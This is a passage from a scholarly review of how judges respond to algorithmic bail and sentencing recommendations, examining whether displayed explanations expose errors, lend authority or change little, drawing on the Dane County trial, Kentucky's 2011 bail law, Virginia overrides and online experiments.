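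A judge can read a rule without seeing why it is sensible. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot follow, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow but whose patterns make no obvious sense. The PSA's points table is easy to follow, but it doesn't show a judge whether an earlier sentence to incarceration deserves its two points. She can much more easily notice that the defendant never served the sentence.

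People who hold this view predict that judges who see reasons will override wrong advice more often and follow right advice as often as before. The second result is hard to achieve. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) points out that a system can be right for the wrong reason, and that a judge who recognizes a bad explanation may reject the good advice it came with.

### Reasons lend authority

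In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that rely on a human to supervise an algorithm. Seven of them require "meaningful" oversight, and some of these recommend explanations so that the official understands what she is overseeing. Green thinks explanations may make her a worse overseer. He cites experiments, mostly with laypeople, in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice more. In one case, this happened even though the explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

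A reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) recall in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* an old finding that people are more willing to let someone use a photocopier if the person adds "because I have to make copies". Informative reasons can also keep a judge from rejecting bad advice. Fok and Weld suggest that if the listed factors match what the judge expected, they confirm her opinion, and if they don't, she may find it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the advice.

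Many wrong recommendations also have credible reasons behind them. Fok and Weld call such recommendations "plausible but wrong". For example, a tool might rate a defendant as likely to miss court because he missed two hearings last year. Both dates are correct, and missed hearings do predict further ones, but he was in hospital on both days and the tool has no field for that. A judge who reads "two missed hearings" sees an accurate and relevant reason for a bad recommendation, and nothing on the page prompts her to ask why he missed them.

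Green also doubts that judges are equipped to catch a tool's errors. Governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to correct the predictions. He thinks assessing someone else's forecast is harder than making one's own. He considers training at best a partial remedy, since earlier studies found that it does not eliminate automation bias.

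Displayed reasons may also give the judge something to cite. Deeks treats the duty to justify a sentence as a motive for examining the tool, but a judge can also meet that duty by repeating the factors on the page. Fear of reversal could also lead her to repeat them if she thinks a reasoned recommendation will make her decision look safe on appeal. Green describes a similar shift of responsibility by officials and companies, who advertise an algorithm as better than human judgment and then blame the human who had the final say when it fails. After police in Detroit arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. A company that had supplied an explanation could add that the user knew the reasons.

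On this view, the court in *State v. Loomis* was wrong to be reassured by the claim that the risk score had made no difference to the sentence, since it wanted such scores to improve sentencing. Green replies that a tool that never changes a decision cannot improve one. Before an agency adopts a tool, he would require it to produce evidence that officials can oversee the tool effectively, and then to submit its case for public approval. He does not rule out that better designs could meet these requirements.

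On the authority view, judges who see reasons will follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. Some of Green's own evidence doesn't fit this view well. He reports that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently override recommendations to release defendants, so advice without reasons has less authority over them than his account of automation bias might suggest. Adding reasons could increase that authority or leave it unchanged.

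### Reasons change little

The main argument for this view comes from judges. Those interviewed by Yacoby and colleagues said that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. At a bail hearing, a judge already has the charge, the criminal record and the lawyers' arguments. The PSA uses a small part of the same material, so an explanation of how it used that part may tell her nothing new about the defendant.

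Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write a tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). *U* is information that the tool lacks, such as a sign of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise from things like fatigue or the defendant's manner. The judge's decision also depends on aims other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. Displayed reasons describe *f* and *X*, so they add nothing to *U* and cannot establish how much punishment a crime deserves.

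Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review field evidence suggesting that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. If judges pay little attention to advice, they may pay even less to the reasons behind it, but some may ignore a bare score because nobody has given them a reason to believe it.

Legal training might also make one kind of explanation hard to use. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that judges are used to asking what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, for instance whether the victim would still have been hurt. A counterfactual explanation of a risk score instead describes a defendant with a different past, and a judge may see no point in considering someone who is not before the court. This argument applies less to a plain list of factors, because a judge can read one without imagining a different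 defendant.

Judges may also lack time to read explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which doctors had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been validated in clinical use. A judge with thirty bail cases to hear in a morning might reasonably want the same kind of evidence.

The prediction is that judges will follow right advice as often as before and wrong advice as often as before.

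### Reasons are owed to the person judged

A person a court may jail has a claim to know why and to respond. Deeks notes that opaque algorithms can weaken a criminal defendant's right to present a defence and people's sense that the government has treated them fairly. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base rights to an explanation on the values of contestation (being able to dispute a decision).

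On this view, the court wronged Eric Loomis even if COMPAS was right about him and he would have reoffended, because he could not examine or answer part of the case against him. The claim is about how a court should treat a person, so no experiment on accuracy could refute it, and it is compatible with any of the three predictions about judges.

Displaying reasons for the defendant's sake would be hardest to reconcile with the authority view, because if reasons make judges too trusting, displaying them may harm him. The court could reduce this danger by giving the reasons to his lawyer early enough for her to reply. The judge would then hear about the hospital as well as the two missed hearings. An experiment in which a judge sits alone with a screen leaves out the lawyer's reply, so it may overstate the danger of displaying reasons in a well-run hearing.

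### Telling the predictions apart

The table applies the predictions to the two invented tools from the first section, one right in 70 of 100 cases and the other in 40. The sizes of the changes are made up, but their directions come from the views.

| What reasons do | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions, better tool | Correct decisions, worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
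| Expose errors | 70% | 40% | 67 | 64 |
| Lend authority | 90% | 90% | 66 | 42 |
| Change little | 70% | 70% | 58 | 46 |

When a tool is usually right, a judge who has learned to catch its errors and a judge who has only become more likely to follow its advice make almost the same number of correct decisions. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would find that reasons help but could not say why. Fok and Weld make this criticism of a group of earlier studies in which the system was much more accurate than the participants. Researchers can distinguish the two judges by scoring decisions separately for right and wrong advice, or by testing with a tool that is often wrong.

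### When a judge checks

Reasons can expose errors and lend authority at the same time. Suppose a judge follows the advice unless she checks it and finds a mistake, and that she checks only when this seems worth the trouble. Let *q* be the probability, in her opinion, that the advice is wrong. Let *L* be the loss from following wrong advice and *c* the cost of checking, measured in the same units. She checks when

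*q* × *L* > *c*

In the table below, *L* is always 100.

| What she sees | *q* | *q* × *L* | *c* | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.3 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Advice with a persuasive reason | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | No |
| Advice with a persuasive reason that is easy to check | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

The persuasive reason stops her from checking because it lowers her doubt without saving her any work. This is an example of the authority view. In the last row her doubt is just as low, but checking takes so little effort that she does it anyway, and she may find an error. She checks when her doubt exceeds *c*/*L*, which comes from dividing both sides of the rule by *L*. That threshold falls from 20% to 5%, while her doubt falls from 30% to 10%. In general, a reason makes checking more worthwhile if it cuts the effort of checking by a larger factor than it cuts her doubt. Here the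 effort falls to a quarter and the doubt to a third.

A reason might also leave both quantities roughly unchanged, or shift them without changing which is larger. If her doubt fell only from 0.3 to 0.25, she would still check, and the experimenter would see no change.

The rule simplifies an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who regard over-reliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the advice, do the task alone or use the explanation to check the advice. She chooses, perhaps unconsciously, whichever option gives the most benefit for the effort. Explanations don't help if checking them takes as much work as the task itself. For example, if a program estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists a figure for each ingredient, checking the list is about as hard as guessing the total. They tested their account on online participants who solved mazes,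 and left the effect of explanations on trust for others to study, so the drop in *q* is an addition to their account, taken from the authority view.

Fok and Weld explain what makes *c* fall. They argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. If a system claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check it in seconds, even though finding it might have taken many minutes. The drawn path can confirm the claim but not refute it, because a path that runs through a wall does not prove that there is no other way out. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also found that the task matters, since written explanations helped laypeople with verbal logic questions but not with visual puzzles.

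Predicting reoffending is one of Fok and Weld's examples of a task where explanations rarely allow verification. A list of influential factors describes how the system reached its forecast but does not show the judge whether it is right. She can quickly check a listed conviction against the court record, but to check the weight given to it she would need a statistician and thousands of old cases. Nobody can check at the bail hearing whether the forecast will prove correct. The error-finding view is therefore most plausible for wrong or missing facts and least plausible for wrong forecasts.

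This also bears on whether an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the tool reached its answer. Rudin thinks it must. Fok and Weld reply that for a single decision faithfulness matters less than verifiability, because even an invented justification helps if it lets the reader confirm the answer. That is true of mazes, where a valid path proves the answer however the system found it, but much less true of bail. If a written rationale mentions a missed hearing that the tool never used, the judge can confirm that the defendant missed it and still not know whether the score is sound. Since she cannot verify the forecast directly, she has to inspect how the tool arrived at it, and an unfaithful explanation misinforms her about that.

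### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a judge who checks will find any error. If she finds it only with probability *d*, she should check when *q* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*. In the last row of the table, checking is then worthwhile only if she is more likely than not to notice the error. When advice is plausible but wrong, *d* is small. For example, she could look up both missed hearings, find them recorded correctly and become more confident in a bad recommendation.

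It also matters whose loss *L* is. A wrongly detained defendant bears most of the harm, while the judge may face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a crime. If she can cite the tool's reasons afterwards, they may lend authority even to advice she distrusts and reduce her loss if that advice is wrong. Suppose this lowers *L* from 100 to 40 while her doubt stays at 0.3. Her expected loss is then 12, less than the original checking burden of 20, so she stops checking even though the reason has not persuaded her of anything.

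Anchoring lies outside the rule altogether, since no value of *c* stops a number from pulling on a judge's estimate.

It is hard to say when a forecast is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a lender who receives the same advice about two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If the outcome determines whether the advice was right, the lender should have followed it for one applicant and rejected it for the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the system could have been expected to do better than the person, given what was known at the time. By that standard, a judge may sensibly rely on advice that turns out badly.

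Vasconcelos and colleagues do not claim that their account extends to courts. Their participants played a low-stakes game with a definite answer and saw explanations that they could easily trust to describe the system's path. They expect high stakes to discourage over-reliance but have not tested this with tasks such as predicting reoffending, and they note that professionals may weigh drawbacks and benefits differently. Unlike these participants, a judge is legally required to consider the case for herself, so she may have considered most of it before she looks at the score. If she has already decided by then, a displayed reason can change how much she doubts the tool and how much effort it takes to check without changing what happens to the defendant.

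## How far recommendations alone move judges

How much displayed reasons can affect decisions depends partly on how much judges follow recommendations. If a bail judge decides as she would have without the advice, reasons have no mistaken influence to correct. If the advice often changes her mind, anything that raises or lowers her trust in it could affect many defendants. Researchers have estimated this influence from experiments with lawyers and laypeople, a randomised trial in a working court, and court records from places where the advice changed.

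### Numbers that carry no information

In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals roll dice before choosing a sentence for a fictional offender. Those who rolled a higher number chose longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this work and a 2021 meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions by Bystranowski and colleagues as evidence that jurors and professional judges are prone to anchoring. Much of that evidence comes from written case descriptions, where the decisions don't affect a real person.

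Mistaken recommendations can also affect real sentences. Legislatures in the United States have long used sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on the offence and the offender's record. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone made an arithmetic error in calculating the recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports their finding that recommendations that were too high or too low affected the sentences, with other features of the case held constant.

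Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count this as anchoring, but a judge with automation bias, who trusted the calculation and never checked it, would behave the same way. The dice experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, because no lawyer expects dice to indicate the right sentence. Anchoring requires a number, so it cannot explain how judges respond to bail recommendations that only name an action.

Laypeople seem to rarely change their predictions about defendants after seeing machine advice. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, participants did so in 7% of cases. That figure may understate the advice's influence, because people have a reason to change their answer only when the advice contradicts it. If the advice had contradicted a fifth of first answers, for example, participants would have changed about a third of those answers.

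### The Dane County trial

The best test with real defendants took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout gave the PSA scores, a recommendation from the older Decision Making Framework, and the defendant's age and criminal history. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job, family or record.

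She then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, a written promise to return to court that requires no payment. The trial ran from 2017 to the end of 2019, but the published results cover only the first year of cases, about 40% of the total. They include 1,891 people, with one hearing each.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation about 70% of the time, but most of that agreement was not caused by the recommendation. She agreed with it nearly as often when she hadn't seen it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) estimates that showing her the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net shift of about six decisions in every hundred toward the recommendation.

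It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. The researchers treat cash bail as a mistake if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this for someone who received cash bail, because he either stayed in jail or went home with money at stake. The table shows what Imai and colleagues could observe about new arrests.

| Decision and result | No PSA shown | PSA shown |
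|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| **Total** | **943** | **948** |

Ben-Michael and colleagues can estimate the difference in unnecessary cash bail between the two columns, though not the amount in either one. Because the case numbers divided people essentially at random, the share who would stay arrest-free on a signature bond, *s*, should be about the same in both groups. Without the PSA, 52.4% of all defendants received a signature bond and stayed arrest-free, so the share who received cash bail unnecessarily is *s* − 52.4%. With the PSA, it is *s* − 53.1%. Subtracting one from the other removes *s*, so the estimated fall in unnecessary cash bail is 0.7 percentage points whatever the value of *s*.

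The opposite mistake, a signature bond followed by an arrest, fell by 1.1 points (first row). Together, the two changes amount to just under two fewer mistakes per hundred cases. A rough calculation from the same counts gives a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the drop could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using more refined methods and slightly updated data, also found no significant change in accuracy, overall or separately by sex and by race. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a gain or loss of several points remains possible.

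Following the PSA more closely might not have helped. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following its recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. If a court considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest, it should prefer the judge's own decisions to the PSA's recommendations.

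The trial's printout gave judges both the recommendation and the main facts behind the scores, and no group received the recommendation alone. The 5.6 points therefore measure the effect of the whole printout, and the trial cannot show whether listing the facts made that effect larger or smaller.

### Overrides in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges often overrode its recommendations to divert people from prison, and that the tool's influence declined over time. They also estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

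Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the decline reassuring because judges who were becoming dependent on the tool would have followed it more over time. Judges may have followed it less because they learned where it was unreliable, but they may also have returned to old habits and rejected good advice.

The pattern of overrides suggests that judges departed from the tool's recommendations for both legitimate and illegitimate reasons. An offender's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended. A judge could defend some of that leniency, because sentencing has aims besides preventing reoffending. Race was also associated with departures from the recommendations, and black offenders received longer sentences, which no legitimate aim of sentencing explains.

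### Which judges override well

In bail cases the law often gives judges narrower aims, which makes overrides easier to evaluate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge receives a page with two scores from 1 to 6, a recommendation, and the risk factors behind the scores. The page also has information the algorithm does not use, including a description of the charges and the defendant's address. A pretrial officer can add aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to the community.

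These judges respond to the advice. Release rates fall sharply at the point where the recommendation changes from release to detention. But the judges also often override the recommendation, both for defendants who appear low-risk and for those who appear high-risk.

To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested, even if she ranks defendants perfectly. If she releases 80% of defendants, they compare those defendants with the 80% to whom the algorithm gives the lowest scores. She does worse than the algorithm if a larger share of her group miss court or are arrested, and better if the share is smaller.

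Calculating *A* is difficult for the same reason as in Dane County, because the algorithm's group includes people whom the judge detained. The researchers relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. For example, if one judge releases 80% of people below a certain score and 12% of those released fail, while another releases 90% and 13% fail, extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimated failure rate of 14%. The researchers made such estimates for many score cut-offs.

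One study of judges in a single city found that 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a judge working with an algorithm can outperform the algorithm alone.

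The 90% figure depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed only that detained defendants might all have behaved well or all have behaved badly, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Several other ways of extrapolating gave similar results, which is somewhat reassuring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the published study covers 62 judges.

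The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores and records. They were similar in age, politics and experience, but much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference was how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predicted a lot. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges also placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges placed more on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

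The mid-Atlantic judges already had a list of the algorithm's factors, and the information that made an override successful was usually not on it. This makes it less likely that such a list would improve overrides much. An explanation of what the algorithm left out might be more useful, if the judge could tell which of the missing facts were important.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation

Kentucky's pretrial system comes closest to a test of a recommendation on its own. Within a day of an arrest, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge, described the case and could mention the defendant's risk level, but did not give the points behind it. The state's tool added up points from a checklist and rated a total of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

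In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk." The method of calculating risk did not change, so a judge who already knew a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about him from the recommendation.

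The legislature was asking judges to release far more defendants without money bail. About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk and so qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants this way. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to set the cut-off at 3 points instead of 13. The cut-off was a policy choice, like the release levels in Montana's grid.

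Albright examined about 131,000 bail decisions from just before the law until mid-2013. The rate of release without money bail rose about 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. That difference is about half the starting rate of 31%.

A second comparison used defendants close to the cut-off. Those with a risk score of 13 received the recommendation and those with 14 did not, although their risks were almost the same. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be spared money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law. Judges had always heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the other, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves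 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, compared with the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who were spared money bail.

A further complication is that the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have started hearing the level and the recommendation at the same time. Albright estimated how common this was from the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

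Let *L* be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". The recommendation's own effect *R* is then

*R* = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

because in the remaining 20% of cases the level was new as well. Albright shows that *L* lies between 0 and 8.1, so *R* lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points. On a base of 16%, this means that the recommendation increased release without money bail by roughly 30–40% in these marginal cases.

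Albright also looked at people with no risk points who had been arrested for misdemeanours. Judges could tell without a tool that these people were low risk, but the rate of release without money bail still rose from 66% by 14 to 15 percentage points. This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

The estimates near the cut-off are less certain than they look, because they rely on less than three months of cases from before the law. The law, about 150 pages long, also changed other things, including which offences led to an arrest. Albright excluded the offences affected by that change, but could not tell whether judges were responding to the recommendation as an algorithm's or as the legislature's. Judges may have complied because elected lawmakers had asked them to, and advice from a software company might have less effect.

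### Modest effects or large ones

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk tools have had at most modest effects, and they see no sign of over-reliance in the available evidence. Their review does not cite Albright, whose estimate of 30–40% seems large.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are in the same units. The printout in Dane County raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, and the recommendation in Kentucky raised lenient decisions near the cut-off by 4.6 to 6.2 points. The Kentucky effect looks large as a percentage increase because few of these defendants had been receiving lenient bail. Both descriptions are accurate, but a court can see how many people the advice affects from the percentage points.

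This does not account for the 15-point increase across all low- and moderate-risk cases in Kentucky, even after allowing for the part that came from making the risk level compulsory. Part of the explanation is probably that Kentucky's recommendation differed more from what judges were already doing. They had been requiring money from most of the people whom the law now recommended releasing without it, whereas the judge in Dane County already agreed with most of the recommendations before seeing them.

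Even in Kentucky, though, an increase of 15 points from 31% brings the rate to only 46%, so judges still rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases where it applied. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give frequent overrides as one of their main reasons for thinking that judges don't over-rely on algorithms. But in Kentucky the advice changed thousands of decisions even though judges overrode it very often.

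Some of the evidence for modest effects is also weak or open to a different reading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, who linked risk tools to what the review calls small reductions in incarceration, with a combined odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants had been going to jail, that ratio would mean a drop to 39%, which most courts would consider substantial. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the estimate can't establish whether the effect is small or large.

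Evidence from immigration detention has a similar problem. According to Albright, Hausman (2024) found that releases by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's algorithm stopped recommending release. This is consistent with recommendations having a large effect, but the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time, and its own staff, not judges, made the decisions.

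### What a null average can hide

The share of defendants who received cash bail in Dane County was almost identical with and without the PSA, which could suggest that the judge ignored it. The rise in agreement shows that she did not. Let *x* be the number of cases in every hundred that moved to cash bail because the PSA recommended it, and let *y* be the number that moved to a signature bond for the same reason. Agreement rose by 5.6 points and cash bail by 0.4, so

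*x* + *y* = 5.6 and *x* − *y* = 0.4

This gives *x* = 3.0 and *y* = 2.6. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the PSA recommended cash bail equally often in both groups. But it suggests that the printout led judges to require cash bail from about three people in every hundred, and to spare almost as many from it. In Kentucky, every recommendation was for leniency, so changes could not cancel out in this way.

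The PSA may also have affected men and women differently. Imai and colleagues report that the judge required cash bail from 21% of women without the PSA and 16% with it, while for men the share rose from 26% to 28%. They call the evidence suggestive, and differences of this size can arise by chance when researchers look at several groups. If these differences are real, the PSA changed how the judge treated women and men without changing the overall average.

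An evaluation can also find no average effect on accuracy when a judge over-relies on the advice in some cases and under-relies on it in others. Suppose the advice changes six decisions in a hundred, three from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The number of correct decisions stays the same, but the judge over-relied on the advice in the first three cases, and those defendants are worse off. She may also have rejected good advice in other cases, since she still disagreed with the PSA more than a quarter of the time.

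Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for one such pattern by comparing cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail with those in which it recommended a signature bond, and found similar results in both groups. They could not sort individual cases by whether the advice was right, because that requires knowing how people who received cash bail would otherwise have behaved. The trial is therefore weak evidence against over-reliance but fairly good evidence against a large overall gain in accuracy.

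### Does following advice protect the judge?

Albright's explanation for Kentucky is that a recommendation makes certain mistakes less costly to the judge. If she releases a defendant without money bail and he commits a crime, she can point out that the state recommended it. In Albright's model, she compares the expected cost to herself of each decision. She sets money bail when

*P*(detained) × *D* < *P*(misconduct) × *B*

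where *P*(detained) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail because he can't pay, *D* is what his detention costs her, *P*(misconduct) is the chance that he misses court or is arrested if she doesn't require money, and *B* is the blame she would then face.

As a made-up example, let *P*(detained) be 50%, *D* be 20 and *B* be 100. The left side is 10, so the judge sets money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 50, that threshold rises to 20%. Defendants between 10% and 20% are now released without money bail, although neither their risk nor her estimate of it has changed. High-risk defendants get no recommendation, so their treatment stays the same. This matches what happened in Kentucky. If recommendations only conveyed information, judges who already knew the risk level would not have changed their decisions.

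But the same result would follow if the recommendation left blame unchanged and doubled *D* to 40. The left side would then be 20, and the threshold would again be 20%. *D* could plausibly rise because a judge who required money now had to give a reason, and she might also have accepted the legislature's view that detaining low-risk people is wrong. Albright's evidence shows that the balance between blame and *D* changed, but not which of them changed.

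McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) offer a more general model of "recommendation-dependent preferences", which Albright cites as the theoretical counterpart to the Kentucky study. In this model, a recommendation can change how much a decision-maker cares about an outcome as well as how likely she thinks it is. Possible reasons include fear of blame and reluctance to depart from a default. The Kentucky results support the general model better than they support the specific claim about blame.

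The direct evidence for that claim is mostly anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics complained that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The first example involves a binding law, which protects a judge from blame much better than advice does, and the second involves a prosecutor rather than a judge.

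Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether following an algorithm protects judges from blame, using survey experiments with members of the American public, and found no such pattern. This seriously weakens the claim that judges are protected. It does less to weaken the claim that judges behave as if they were, because they act on the blame they expect. A judge might also worry more about a newspaper, an election opponent or an appeal court than about the average survey respondent.

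*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the public noticeably safer.

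Fear of blame would explain this, since ignoring a warning about a dangerous defendant can hurt a judge most just before a vote. However, a judge who wanted to look tough would also detain more high-risk people then, whether or not an algorithm had recommended it. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly varying whether outsiders can see the recommendation. Judges who fear blame for departing from it would follow it more often when it is public, while judges who find it convincing would follow it equally often either way.

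## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Studies in real courts can rarely isolate the effect of displayed reasons. In Dane County, for example, the judge received the recommendation and the facts behind it on one printout, so the trial could not separate their effects. Experiments can separate them by giving everyone the same advice and only some people an explanation. Most participants in these experiments have been laypeople or students, and few of the tasks have involved courts.

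### Laypeople forecasting pretrial risk

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports the experiments closest to a bail hearing. Green and Chen recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. In the other, 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real people whose outcomes were on record, and estimated the risk in steps of ten percentage points.

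The pretrial tool used a defendant's age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions and any missed hearing. It was about as accurate as the tools that courts use. One group of 191 people saw only the profiles, and a second group of 200 also saw the tool's percentage. A third, of 174, saw the percentage and an explanation, which listed the facts that had notably raised or lowered the tool's estimate for that defendant. Green and Chen hoped that the list would prevent double counting, where someone raises their estimate above the tool's because of a missed hearing that the tool has already taken into account.

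They scored each forecast as

1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person missed court, was arrested or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 1. The last row of the table is a calculation from the share of bad outcomes among the people in the profiles, which was 32.3% for defendants and 26.0% for borrowers.

| Source of the forecast | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
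| Participants with the profile only | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants with the profile and the tool's percentage | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering "30%" every time | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Adding the explanation made no significant difference to the scores in the second row, though the study could have missed a small benefit. Another group, who made their own forecast before seeing the tool's, scored 0.782 for defendants, and that gain of 0.008 was only just significant. An explanation had plenty of room to help, because people did badly even with the tool. As the last row shows, they would have scored slightly better by ignoring every profile and answering "30%" each time.

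Green and Chen also asked participants how accurate they thought the tool was. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the tool was more accurate for some people than for others. Among those who saw explanations, judgments of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy, in cases about either defendants or borrowers.

A second test measured whether people relied on the tool more when its forecast scored well. People who saw explanations did so for borrowers (*p* = 0.006), and no other way of presenting the loan forecasts had this result. For defendants, people who saw explanations relied on the tool *less* when it scored better, as did people who saw only the percentage. The loan result is the most encouraging in the study, but it is one of ten such tests, and a standard correction for ten tests raises the *p*-value to 0.06, just above the usual 0.05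 threshold.

This second test is also very demanding. If the tool gives a defendant a 30% risk, its forecast scores 0.91 if he behaves well and 0.51 if he doesn't. A participant would have to foresee what the defendant would do to rely on the tool more in the first case than in the second. So failing the test doesn't show that participants overlooked errors they could have caught.

### Racial differences in reliance

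*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) provides a baseline for racial differences when no one sees an explanation. In this earlier experiment, 554 laypeople made similar pretrial forecasts with or without a risk score. The score raised people's estimates 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. People were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was black.

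In the later experiments, Green and Chen measured the tool's influence as

(*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

where *b* is the average forecast by people without the tool, *r* is the tool's forecast and *p* is the forecast by someone who has seen it. An influence of 0 means that the person ignored the tool, and 1 means that he adopted its figure. When the tool's forecast was the higher one, its influence among people who saw only the percentage was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. If people without the tool would say 40% and the tool says 60%, for example, these figures imply a forecast of 50% for a black defendant and about 42% for a white one.

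With explanations, the gap was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence of an improvement, because a gap can miss significance by chance. On the other measure, people who saw explanations still clearly tended to go above the tool's forecast for black defendants and below it for white defendants. The profiles contained only the facts the tool used, plus race and gender, which it did not use. A list of the tool's reasons gave participants no cause to reconsider what they were adding themselves.

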